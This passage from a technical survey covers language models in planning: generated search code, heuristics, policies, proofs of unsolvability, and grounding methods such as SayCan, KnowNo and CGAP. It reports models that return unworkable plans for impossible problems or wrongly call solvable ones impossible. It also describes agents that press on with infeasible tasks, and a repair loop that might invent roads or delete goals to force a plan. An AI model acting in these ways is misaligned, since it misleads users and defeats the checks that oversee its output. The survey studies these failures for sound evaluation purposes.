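| Logic questions | 90% | 100% | 100% | 2.0–4.8 |

The minimum is two calls, one for each function. Thought of Search, in which a person gave the feedback, needed between 2.2 and 3.8 calls, so automating the feedback added few calls for the larger models.

Average accuracy across all five kinds of problem rose from 53% to 79% after the soundness tests and to 96% after the completeness tests. The soundness tests brought the larger gain, but they also came first, when there were more errors to fix.

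A developer with a validator can generate the code several times and keep the best version. Counting only the best version from each model, three of the five models reached 100% on every kind of problem. The other two were GPT-4o-mini, which reached 83% in Blocksworld, and Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 82% in Sokoban.

### A block that vanishes

In Blocksworld, the robot's hand can lift a block off another only if nothing is on top of the block and the hand is empty. Code from three of the five models checked the first condition but not the second. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The correct plan has six actions: lift A, put it down, lift B, put it down, lift C, and place it on B. The faulty code lets the hand lift B while still holding A. Because the state has room for only one held block, B overwrites A, and A disappears from the state. This plan skips the action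 of putting A down, so breadth-first search finds it before the correct one.

The partial soundness test for Blocksworld compares the number of blocks with nothing on top to the number of blocks on the table, since every tower has one of each. It misses this error because a held block is in neither group. Checking that every block still appears in the state would catch it. Cao and colleagues report that further feedback often fixed the code.

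Code can also pass every test and still be wrong. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a Sokoban program that checked for walls but not for other boxes, so the player could push one box into another's square. Without a partial soundness test, the program passed all the tests but solved none of the evaluation problems. Cao and colleagues concede that passing the tests guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, and that the code may not improve from one round to the next. They therefore validated every solution.

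The Sokoban set contained only 11 problems, and Fast Downward could solve each one in under five seconds without a heuristic. On larger problems, an uninformed search runs out of time even if its code is correct.

### Heuristics written by a model

Asking a model for a heuristic is safer, because a heuristic only determines which state the search explores next and so can't make a sound search unsound. The same is true of the model's ratings in a tree search that discards nothing.

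On a finite problem, the search also stays complete as long as every estimate is a finite number. An estimate of infinity means that the goal can't be reached from a state, so the planner can drop that state. If the estimate is wrong and the state is on the only route to the goal, the search is incomplete. A heuristic that crashes or never finishes can also stop the search.

Optimality is usually no longer guaranteed, because it requires both a suitable search algorithm and an admissible heuristic. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) did not aim for optimality in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. They used greedy best-first search, which explores the state with the lowest heuristic estimate and ignores the number of steps already taken, and they told the model that the heuristic need not be admissible.

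Their prompt contained the domain file, a small and a large training problem, heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist. One item on the checklist was that the heuristic must return a finite value for every solvable state. They requested 25 heuristics per domain, ran each on the training problems and kept the one that solved the most problems. With DeepSeek-R1, this cost about $0.77 per domain. Of the heuristics it generated, 8.5% crashed on every training problem.

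The heuristic selected for Blocksworld shows why the plans may not be optimal. For each misplaced block that the goal mentions, it adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it. If A is on B and B is on C, and the goal is the reverse order, B contributes 3 and C contributes 5. The heuristic therefore estimates at least 8 actions when 6 are enough, because it counts A twice, once for each block beneath it.

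Corrêa and colleagues tested the heuristics on 720 problems from eight domains, most of them far larger than the training problems. In Blocksworld, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. All the results below use greedy best-first search. The FF heuristic is a standard estimate that works in any domain.

| Planner | Heuristic | Solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
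| Pyperplan | FF | 243 |
| Pyperplan | written by DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |
| Fast Downward | FF | 295 |
| Fast Downward | best traditional heuristic | 324 |
| Fast Downward | learned from the training problems | 371 |

Pyperplan is a slow teaching program and Fast Downward is written in much faster C++, so the model's heuristics had to make up for a large speed disadvantage. Most of the gain over FF in Pyperplan came from three domains: Blocksworld (66 problems solved against 24), Spanner (70 against 30) and Transport (59 against 29). In Floortile, the model's heuristic solved only four problems, compared with ten for FF. The comparison isolates the heuristic, so it doesn't show that Pyperplan would beat a full competition planner such as Scorpion Maidu.

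The checklist only has an instruction not to give an infinite estimate to a state that can still lead to the goal. A developer can enforce this with a few lines of code that replace infinity with a large number and supply a default value if the heuristic crashes or takes too long. On a finite problem, the search is then complete whatever the model wrote. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Spanner already avoids infinity without this code. The agent in Spanner can't go back for a tool it has left behind, so some states can't lead to the goal. When a nut has no tool available, the heuristic adds a large number to the estimate, which moves the state to the back of the queue without deleting it.

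### Checking landmarks before using them

A model can also propose landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes LAMA, a planner that estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks not yet achieved. In the truck problem, the landmarks are the package being in the truck, the truck being in London and the package being in London. The estimate is three at the start and two after the package is loaded.

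A program can check a proposed landmark by removing every action that makes the fact true and testing whether the goal is still reachable. An exact test would be as hard as planning, so the program uses the quick reachability check that ignores every effect that makes a fact false. Without "load", the package can never reach London, so "the package is in the truck" is a landmark. If Paris had a second truck and the model proposed "the package is in truck 1", the program would reject it because the package could still travel in truck 2.

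This check never approves a false landmark, because ignoring those effects can only make the goal easier to reach. It may reject a true one, which only makes the heuristic less informative. LAMA already extracts landmarks before it searches, so a model is useful here only if it suggests some that LAMA would miss.

### Policies that act without searching

Some domains need no search at all. If a road joins every pair of cities, this policy can deliver any number of packages with one truck:

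```
for each package p that is not in its goal city:
    if the truck is not in p's city, drive there
    load p
    drive to p's goal city
    unload p
```

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such programs in Python for seven PDDL domains. GPT-4 summarised each domain, proposed a strategy in words and then wrote the code. Another program ran the code on training problems and sent any errors back to GPT-4. The researchers found GPT-4 surprisingly good at this.

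A search can recover from a bad choice by returning to another state in its queue, but a policy like this one commits to every action. The delivery policy fails if a package starts aboard the truck, because a loaded package can't be loaded again. If every test problem starts with the packages on the ground, the tests won't reveal this. Similarly, the Spanner domain file allows any layout of locations, but all the competition problems use a one-way corridor, so a policy that assumes this layout could pass every test.

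For a policy, soundness is easier to enforce than completeness, and it matters more. The program that runs the policy can compute the state after each action, refuse any action that isn't applicable, and return the plan only if the goal holds at the end, so every returned plan is valid. When the policy fails, the system can detect this and call a classical planner, so an incomplete policy adds some time. An unsound policy could lead to an invalid plan being carried out, such as one that sends out an empty truck. *Language Models for PDDL Planning* (Chen et al., 2025) takes this approach. Its system, LMPlan, generates policies that are sound relative to the domain file without a separate verifier.

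*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic et al., 2026) is also designed to keep plans short. It stores a collection of Python policies for a domain. It prompts GPT-4o with a few of them, along with their scores and error messages, to write a new one that combines and changes them. VAL checks each policy's plans on five to ten training problems. A policy's score is its average plan length, with a large penalty for every failure. In each of ten rounds, GenePlan generates ten new policies this way and keeps the best ten of the old and new ones combined.

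GenePlan's policies solved all 240 test problems, 30 from each of eight domains, while Fast Downward's LAMA configuration solved 234 with 30 minutes per problem. Some of GenePlan's plans were longer, though, and its average plan-quality score was 0.91 against Fast Downward's 0.93. This is the competition's score, which counts an unsolved problem as zero. In a domain about managing research projects, GenePlan scored only 0.71 against 1.00.

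Writing a policy took an average of 645 seconds and $1.82 per domain, and the finished policy then solved each problem in about half a second. The policy saves time overall once the number of problems exceeds

T_write / (T_planner − T_policy),

where T_write is the time needed to write it and the other two terms are the times per problem. In a trading domain where Fast Downward took 394 seconds per problem, two problems were enough. In a hiking domain where it took under three seconds, it would take 355.

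Policies do not work in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out and no simple strategy avoids all such traps. GenePlan instead wrote a search program, which solved none of the problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them. When Murray and colleagues replaced the names in the domain files with generic ones such as "action1", GenePlan failed on every problem in all eight domains. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do far better on renamed problems when they write plans directly, so they might also write better policies from them.

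The failure rate on similar problems could still be about 10% after 30 successes out of 30 in a domain, by the rule of thumb for tests without failures.

### Proofs instead of tests

A proof can cover every input, including untested ones. It could show that a successor function satisfies succ(s) = R(s) for every state s, or that a goal test accepts exactly the goal states. An attempt to prove the latter for the make-24 code would have failed at the puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8. For a heuristic, the proof must show that the code always finishes and never assigns infinity to a solvable state, and for a policy, that it returns a valid plan for every solvable problem in its family.

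A language model can write such proofs without anyone having to trust it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is the LLM-Modulo loop with a proof checker in place of VAL.

Models have become much better at this work. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming tasks in the proof language Lean. Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the tasks and certified 87.5% of the implementations.

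Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these test entry points, Claude proved that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

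Planning requires a much stronger property than not crashing. A successor function that always returns an empty list never crashes, but it makes the search useless. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code meets its published specification, which is closer to what planning needs. A puzzle's successor function is usually far shorter than zlib, so current models could probably prove one correct if they had a specification for it.

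Writing that specification is now the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the point applies to planning, where the specification is the domain model. If the domain model already exists in PDDL, a planner can derive the successor function from it, so there is little reason to have a language model write one. If the rules exist only in prose, somebody has to formalise them before anything can be proved, and they can make the same mistakes as they would when writing a PDDL file.

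Proofs are more useful for policies, because a verifier can check a policy's plans one at a time but can't show that the policy will always find one. The delivery policy has a short proof, which assumes that a road joins every pair of cities and that every package starts on the ground. Before each pass through the loop, all the packages are on the ground, and those already handled are in their goal cities. A pass uses at most four applicable actions to take one package to its goal city and leaves the others where they were, so the same is true before the next pass. With k packages, the policy therefore delivers everything in at most 4k actions. The proof covers every starting position that meets the assumptions, however many cities and packages there are. Without the assumption that packages start on the ground, the proof fails before the first pass, in the same case that the tests had missed.

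## Establishing that no plan exists

VAL can check a returned plan by going through its steps once, but it cannot check a report that no plan exists, because that report is a claim about every possible sequence of actions. A foundation model can make this claim in one word, and an incomplete search can reach it by stopping too early. Unsolvable problems therefore expose incompleteness more clearly than solvable ones, where a lucky guess can produce a valid plan without a systematic search.

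Sometimes the user hopes that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues mention network security, where an analyst may want to certify that an attacker has no way in.

### Models given impossible problems

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 100 small Blocksworld problems that they had made unsolvable by adding one "X is on Y" fact to each goal. For example, if a goal already puts A on B and B on C, adding C on A requires a circular tower. o1-preview identified the problem as unsolvable in only 27% of cases. In 19% it returned an empty plan, which would be correct only if the goal already held, and in 54% it returned a full plan that could not work.

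Newer reasoning models do much better, at least on short problems. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on 1,000 everyday problems in Bangla about schedules, routes and budgets. Of these, 256 were impossible because one quantity had been changed, for instance by requiring 187 units when only 186 are available. Every prompt explained how to report that a problem has no solution. The table combines the two studies.

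| Model | Impossible: recognised | Impossible: gave a plan | Impossible: empty or unusable answer | Solvable: called impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Blocksworld | 27% | 54% | 19% | 0% |
| o1-preview, Blocksworld with random names | 16% | 79% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 64% | 36% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 90% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 8% | 0% | 2.6% |
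| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.8% |

The last column determines how far a user can trust an answer of "impossible". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are impossible. At the rates for random names, o1-preview would correctly reject 16 of them but also reject about 104 of the 900 solvable requests, so only 13% of its "impossible" answers would be right. The figure would be 15% for Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning and 93% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

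Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B seems to have answered "infeasible" when it had merely failed to find a plan. From the easy problems to the hard ones, its share of correct plans fell from 37% to 7%, while its share of correct refusals rose from 54% to 67%. Training can make this confusion worse. After Masud and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct answers, it recognised 95% of the impossible problems in a held-out set but also called 90% of the solvable ones impossible. A program that always answers "infeasible" would recognise every impossible problem, so a test must also report how often solvable problems are called impossible. The planning competition for unsolvable problems was stricter and disqualified a planner from any domain in which it wrongly called a problem unsolvable.

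GPT-6.1 Sol missed one of 256 impossible problems, so its true miss rate on similar problems could be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence. In the problem it missed, it exceeded a budget of 61,799 taka by one taka but reported a total of 60,300. A few lines of code would have caught the error. Its score also may not carry over to longer planning problems, because a single sum can reveal a budget conflict, whereas showing that a Sokoban puzzle is impossible may require checking thousands of reachable positions.

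A model that is good at finding plans may still fail to recognise when a problem has none. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested older models without built-in reasoning on tasks from five planning domains. They made ten tasks impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. With a prompt that asked for written reasoning, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten impossible ones. Across all models and methods, impossibility was recognised in 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks (9%) and wrongly claimed in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), every model also had difficulty with unsolvable problems, and no single feature of a problem, such as its number of goals, consistently predicted failure.

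How often a model refuses an impossible task also depends on why the task is impossible. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 100 tasks for tool-using agents in several ways. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints, 75% of those that lacked a necessary tool, and 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72%, 16% and 19%, respectively. Missing information differs from a contradiction because the agent may be able to ask for it.

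In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible by removing the tools that three strong models had all used when they succeeded. Although the prompt told each agent to judge feasibility before starting, GPT-5.5 carried on in an average of 23.5% of cases and the worst model in 73.9%. Like an incomplete search, this method can't prove that no plan exists, because a task might still be solvable without the removed tools. When people checked 283 of the tasks, they confirmed just over 94% as impossible.

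### Certificates that another program can check

Breadth-first search settles the question by emptying its queue, as it did for the truck problem without roads. The user then has to trust that the planner has no bugs. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, removed the need for this trust by having the planner produce a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate describes a set of states S with three properties:

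- S contains the initial state.
- S contains no goal state.
- Every action applicable in a state of S leads to another state of S.

If such a set S exists, every sequence of applicable actions starts in S and stays there, so it never reaches a goal. Conversely, if a problem has no solution, the set of all states reachable from the start has all three properties, so every unsolvable problem has a certificate.

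The set can be huge and still have a short description. Suppose twenty packages and a truck are in Paris, no road leads to London, and the goal includes getting package 1 to London. Each package can be on the ground or aboard, so the search would visit 2²⁰ states, or about a million. One certificate is the set of all states in which these three facts are false:

```
(at t1 london)   (at p1 london)   (road paris london)
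```

The checker first confirms that the facts are false at the start and that the goal requires one of them, then goes through the actions. Driving to London requires the road, unloading in London requires the truck to be there, and loading never puts anything in a city. No action can make any of the three facts true, so the set is closed, and the checker doesn't have to list a million states. It tests this by combining a formula for the set with a formula for each action. The test takes polynomial time in the size of the formulas if the planner writes them in one of several restricted forms.

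A planner that prunes states must justify each pruning with a separate closed set. In Sokoban, for example, a box against an outer wall can never leave that wall, so the states with the box there form a closed set. The same requirement would expose a faulty heuristic written by a language model. If the heuristic assigned an infinite estimate to a solvable state, no certificate could justify pruning that state, because every closed set that contains a solvable state also contains a goal.

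Producing and checking certificates adds noticeable work. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, a shorter account of the method by Eriksson and colleagues, reports that one version of Fast Downward found 212 problems unsolvable. It produced certificates for 136 of them within its limits, and the checker verified 123. Another version, with a different heuristic, found 223 problems unsolvable, and the checker verified certificates for 155. Every certificate that the checker finished checking was valid.

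Better engineering could raise these numbers but probably can't make every certificate short. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP equals PSPACE. Deciding unsolvability is PSPACE-complete. If every unsolvable problem had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, deciding unsolvability would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE.

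Wang and Abdulaziz address planning problems whose actions take time and can overlap. Their system translates the problem into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and a model checker searches the automata for a route to the goal. A certificate about the automata applies to the original problem only if the translation is correct, so they verified the translation with a proof assistant. They used an existing, formally verified checker for the certificates. A language model that translates a request into PDDL performs a similar step without a proof that the translation is correct.

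A claim that a plan is optimal needs the same kind of evidence, because it means that no better plan exists. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates of optimality. In principle, a language model could also propose certificates of unsolvability, and the checker would reject any wrong one, just as VAL rejects an invalid plan.

### Naming the constraints that conflict

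When no plan exists, a constraint solver can show why by returning an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold together. Suppose a traveller wants a direct flight, two nights in a hotel and a visit to a free museum for at most $500. If the cheapest direct flight costs $400 and the cheapest room $80 a night, the core would contain the budget, the flight and the hotel, and dropping the museum wouldn't make the trip possible.

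The core also helps find mistakes in the model's translation. If it contains a constraint that the traveller never asked for, the code is probably wrong and the trip may be possible. A core may not reveal every conflict at once. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible holiday requests, 27 of which were impossible for more than one reason. Their travel planner therefore runs the solver again after each change and gets a new core if the request is still impossible.

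Many solvers look only for plans up to a fixed number of steps, so they can prove only that no plan exists within that limit. The experiments in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), for example, prove that several problems with continuous change have no plan within a given depth. For a problem with finitely many states, ruling out plans up to a high enough limit proves that no plan exists at all. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a problem with N states needs at most N − 1 steps. The original truck problem has six states, so ruling out all plans of up to five steps would be enough. For larger problems, the required limit is usually far too high to check in practice.

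### NOPLAN and LIMIT

Many systems report a finished search and an interrupted one in the same way. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CGAP, a planner for tool-using agents that reports them differently. CGAP compiles the agent's list of tools into PDDL, uses a language model to turn the request into goals, and runs breadth-first search. The search returns NOPLAN if it expands every reachable state without reaching the goals, and LIMIT if it expands 2,048 states first. That budget is small, since twelve independent true-or-false facts already give 4,096 states.

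Shrestha and colleagues prove that after a NOPLAN result, no sequence of calls that passes the system's checks can complete the request. The PDDL is a simplification that records whether a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to. The proof still holds because every permitted sequence of real calls corresponds to a valid plan in the simplified problem, so if the simplified problem has no plan, the real one can't be completed either. However, a plan for the simplified problem may need extra calls before it works in the real one.

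NOPLAN still means only that no plan exists for the compiled list of tools and the goals. CGAP often infers which tool can supply another's input by comparing field names. If one tool returns a "destination" and the next requires a "city", the system may miss the connection and report NOPLAN for a request that the tools could handle. The goals may also be wrong because the language model misread the request. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often searches end in NOPLAN rather than LIMIT, so the practical value of the proof is unclear.

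### What each design can report

Only a search that finishes without discarding a possible route can establish that no plan exists. The table shows how this rule applies to the designs covered so far.

| Design | Meaning of a failure to return a plan | Possible cause of a false "no plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | none found, or the model's opinion that none exists | the model gives up or misjudges the problem |
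| Loop with a verifier | none found | the system passes on the model's opinion |
| Tree search that discards states | none found | the program dropped the only route to the goal |
| Search that keeps every state | no plan exists, if the queue empties | the successor code omits an action |
| Model writes PDDL for a complete planner | no plan exists, if the planner finishes | the file lacks a road or has an extra precondition |
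| Model writes constraints for a solver | no plan exists within the step limit, if the solver finishes | the code contains a constraint that nobody wanted |
| Search with a model-written heuristic | no plan exists, if the queue empties and every pruned state was a dead end | the heuristic gave a solvable state an infinite estimate |
| Model-written policy | none found | the system treats the policy's failure as a proof |

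If the only error in a generated description is a missing precondition, a planner's finding that no plan exists is still correct, because omitting a precondition doesn't rule out any valid plan. A developer who doubts such a finding can therefore remove the preconditions that the model may have invented and run the planner again. If there is still no plan, those preconditions were not the cause.

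### Acting on the answer

Once a search has finished without finding a plan, more computing time is useless. The operator should find out whether the obstacle exists in the world or only in the problem description. Some planning tools help by computing what *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) calls "excuses", changes to the initial state that would make the problem solvable. For the truck, an excuse would be a road from Paris to London. If there is a ferry, the file needs correcting, but if there is no way across, the user has to change the request.

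An automatic repair loop that treats every "no plan" result as a mistake in the PDDL may keep editing until the planner finds a plan, perhaps by adding a road that doesn't exist or deleting a goal. The operator should therefore require confirmation for any edit that adds an initial fact or removes a requirement.

After LIMIT or a timeout, the operator should tell the user that it is still unknown whether a plan exists. A larger budget, a different planner or a few candidate plans from a foundation model may still lead to one. If the solver has ruled out only plans up to a certain length, the next step is to search for longer ones. Failed samples from a model also leave the question open, because the user rarely knows how likely each sample was to succeed.

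When a foundation model reports that a request is impossible, the operator should check the claim. If a formal description of the problem exists, a complete planner may settle the question in seconds. If not, the model can list requirements that may conflict, and a person or a short program can test whether they do. An empty plan should be disregarded unless the goal already holds.

An agent that can't run such a check has to weigh the risk of abandoning a task it could have finished against the risk of wasting money, and possibly making changes it can't undo, on a task it can't finish. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, where a payment tool was missing, stopping at once cost less than a tenth as much as continuing until the task failed. Pausing to ask the user is often the best compromise, especially before an irreversible action.

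## Tying plans to actions the agent can perform

A plan can read well and still name a tool, an object or a skill that the agent doesn't have. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, but the kitchen may not have one, or the robot may be unable to operate it. A model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple may answer that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one.

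Grounding means tying the words of a plan to actions the agent can perform and objects that are present. A domain model provides some of this grounding. For instance, the planning library that Saraiva and Kirste used rejects any fact about an undeclared object. But a declared sponge may not be in the room, and a robot with the skill "pick up the sponge" will still fail if the sponge is out of reach.

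Several methods try to close this gap by choosing a next step that will probably work, keeping the rate of wrong choices below a chosen limit, ensuring that every tool call has its inputs, or keeping the route consistent with everything observed so far. None of these alone ensures that the agent reaches the goal.

### Scoring each skill by its chance of success

SayCan, the system that Ahn and colleagues built, doesn't let the language model write a plan freely. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and the language model gives each description a probability of being the right next step. It therefore can't choose a skill that the robot lacks. A separate network estimates from the camera image how likely each skill is to succeed at that moment. If i is the instruction, s the current state and ℓ the description of a skill, SayCan picks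 the skill with the highest value of

p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ).

The product rests on the assumption that a skill advances the task with probability p(ℓ | i) if it succeeds and not at all if it fails. The success estimates come from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it doesn't, so the expected reward is the probability of success.

Suppose the robot has just heard about the spill and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

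| Skill | Language model's preference | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| pick up the apple | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The language model alone would have the robot reach for a sponge that isn't there, while SayCan has it find one first. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. With the sponge in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, which would make picking it up the next step. The process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

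This rule makes the next step likely to work, but it doesn't account for later steps. Like a tree search that keeps only one state per round, it can reach a dead end and be unable to backtrack.

The robot trials are now mainly of historical interest. With Google's PaLM as the language model, SayCan attempted 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it chose correctly for 81% and carried out 60%. Without the success estimates, only 67% of the sequences in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimates therefore roughly halved planning errors there, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues describe grounding as nearly doubling performance. The estimates mattered most for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where they raised the share of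 correct sequences from 18% to 64%.

The language model caused 65% of the errors and the success estimates caused the rest. On long tasks, the language model often ended the plan too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. With added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because its movements failed.

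### Asking for help at a calibrated rate

SayCan chooses the highest-scoring action even when the second-highest score is almost as high. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the robot asks a person in such cases. The paper's example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

In KnowNo, the language model first proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers with a letter, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long descriptions, because a description's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink with length.

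These confidences may be far from the true rates. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses them to build a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, 1 − ε. It needs a calibration step:

1. Collect N example situations and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. For each example, compute κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option).
3. Sort the N values of κ from lowest to highest, and let q̂ be the value at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.
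4. In a new situation, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the position is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. If the 341st value is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.07. If the confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal one and less than 0.07 for every other option, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If only one option remains, it acts without asking.

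The proof assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples. Its κ is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and if it is, the right option passes the threshold. The robot then either takes the right step or offers it to a person, who picks it.

The argument does not depend on how good the model's confidence estimates are, but a worse model produces larger sets and therefore more questions. On kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the answer letters D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

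The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new situations, so a developer who keeps using one set could get a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version that holds for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 examples, this means calibrating for about 89% to guarantee 85%. The number of examples also limits how high the guarantee can be. Above 400/401, or about 99.75%, the position in step 3 would exceed 400, and the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time.

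If each of ten independent steps in a plan were right 85% of the time, the whole plan would be right only about 20% of the time. The steps also can't be treated as independent samples from one distribution, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by the lowest confidence at any step. That score passes the threshold exactly when every step's confidence does, so the robot can apply one threshold step by step and the guaranteed rate still covers the entire plan.

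The table shows the results on two physical robots.

| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| The same, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| The same, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | – |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tests, but the robot completed fewer of the kitchen tasks than it planned correctly. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action, that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects, and that the person answers correctly. The person had to help in nearly every sorting trial.

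The assumption most likely to fail is that new situations resemble the calibration examples. If someone calibrates a robot in a tidy kitchen and moves it to a workshop, the bound no longer applies, and the user gets no warning. Even in the same kitchen, the bound covers only the average success rate across situations. If 80% of situations are clear and the robot always gets those right, it can meet an 85% target while getting only a quarter of the unclear ones right.

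### Planning over declared tools

Software agents have an advantage over robots, because each of their tools comes with a description of the inputs it needs. CGAP, the October 2026 planner whose NOPLAN and LIMIT results came up earlier, compiles these descriptions into PDDL by fixed rules: required inputs become preconditions and outputs become effects. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a user wants next Monday's forecast for both Paris and Nice, plus Tuesday's for Nice alone. In simplified form, the actions are:

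```
(:action lookup_city
  :precondition (available city)
  :effect (and (available lat) (available lon)))

(:action resolve_date
  :precondition (available day)
  :effect (available date))

(:action forecast_1
  :precondition (and (available lat) (available lon) (available date))
  :effect (success request_1))
```

Each requested forecast gets its own copy of the last action, so the problem has three goals. The shortest plan has five steps: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The request really takes seven calls, because Nice needs its own coordinates and Tuesday its own date. The PDDL leaves this out because nobody knows what a tool will return before calling it. CGAP fills the gap as it goes:

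1. A language model lists the requested results and marks the passage of the user's message that asks for each one.
2. Breadth-first search finds a shortest plan, or reports that it found none.
3. The language model chooses to carry out the next action, to insert up to four supporting calls, or to stop and ask the user.
4. The program checks the call's preconditions, inputs and permissions before making it.
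5. If the call should deliver a requested result, fixed checks and a language model compare the response with the request. Only an accepted result counts towards the goal.
6. If a call fails or the check rejects its result, the search runs again from the current state.

After the Paris forecast, no earlier response contains the coordinates of Nice, so the language model inserts a second city lookup. The program accepts an insertion only if the rest of the plan remains valid.

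The language model fills in each argument by selecting a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier response, along with a converter from a fixed list, such as one that turns the text "2" into a number. Because the model never writes the value itself, the agent can't make up an order number. It can still select the wrong one, just as it could use the coordinates of Paris for the forecast in Nice. The check in step 5 should catch this, but it runs after the call, which may already have cancelled the wrong order.

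Shrestha and colleagues prove that, whatever the language model proposes, every call's preconditions hold in the recorded state, and every value in the call has a source or is a default the developer set. The calls are therefore executable according to the tool descriptions. The proof doesn't cover whether a call concerns the right city or customer.

The researchers compared CGAP with a plain agent that calls the same tools in a loop. ToolSandbox simulates a phone assistant and scores how closely the agent's run matches annotated milestones. The other columns give the percentage of tasks solved in ComplexFuncBench (travel requests), BFCL (long conversations), and τ²-bench (customer service for a shop).

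| Language model | Agent | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | plain | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | CGAP | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | plain | 58.6 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | CGAP | 83.1 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 |
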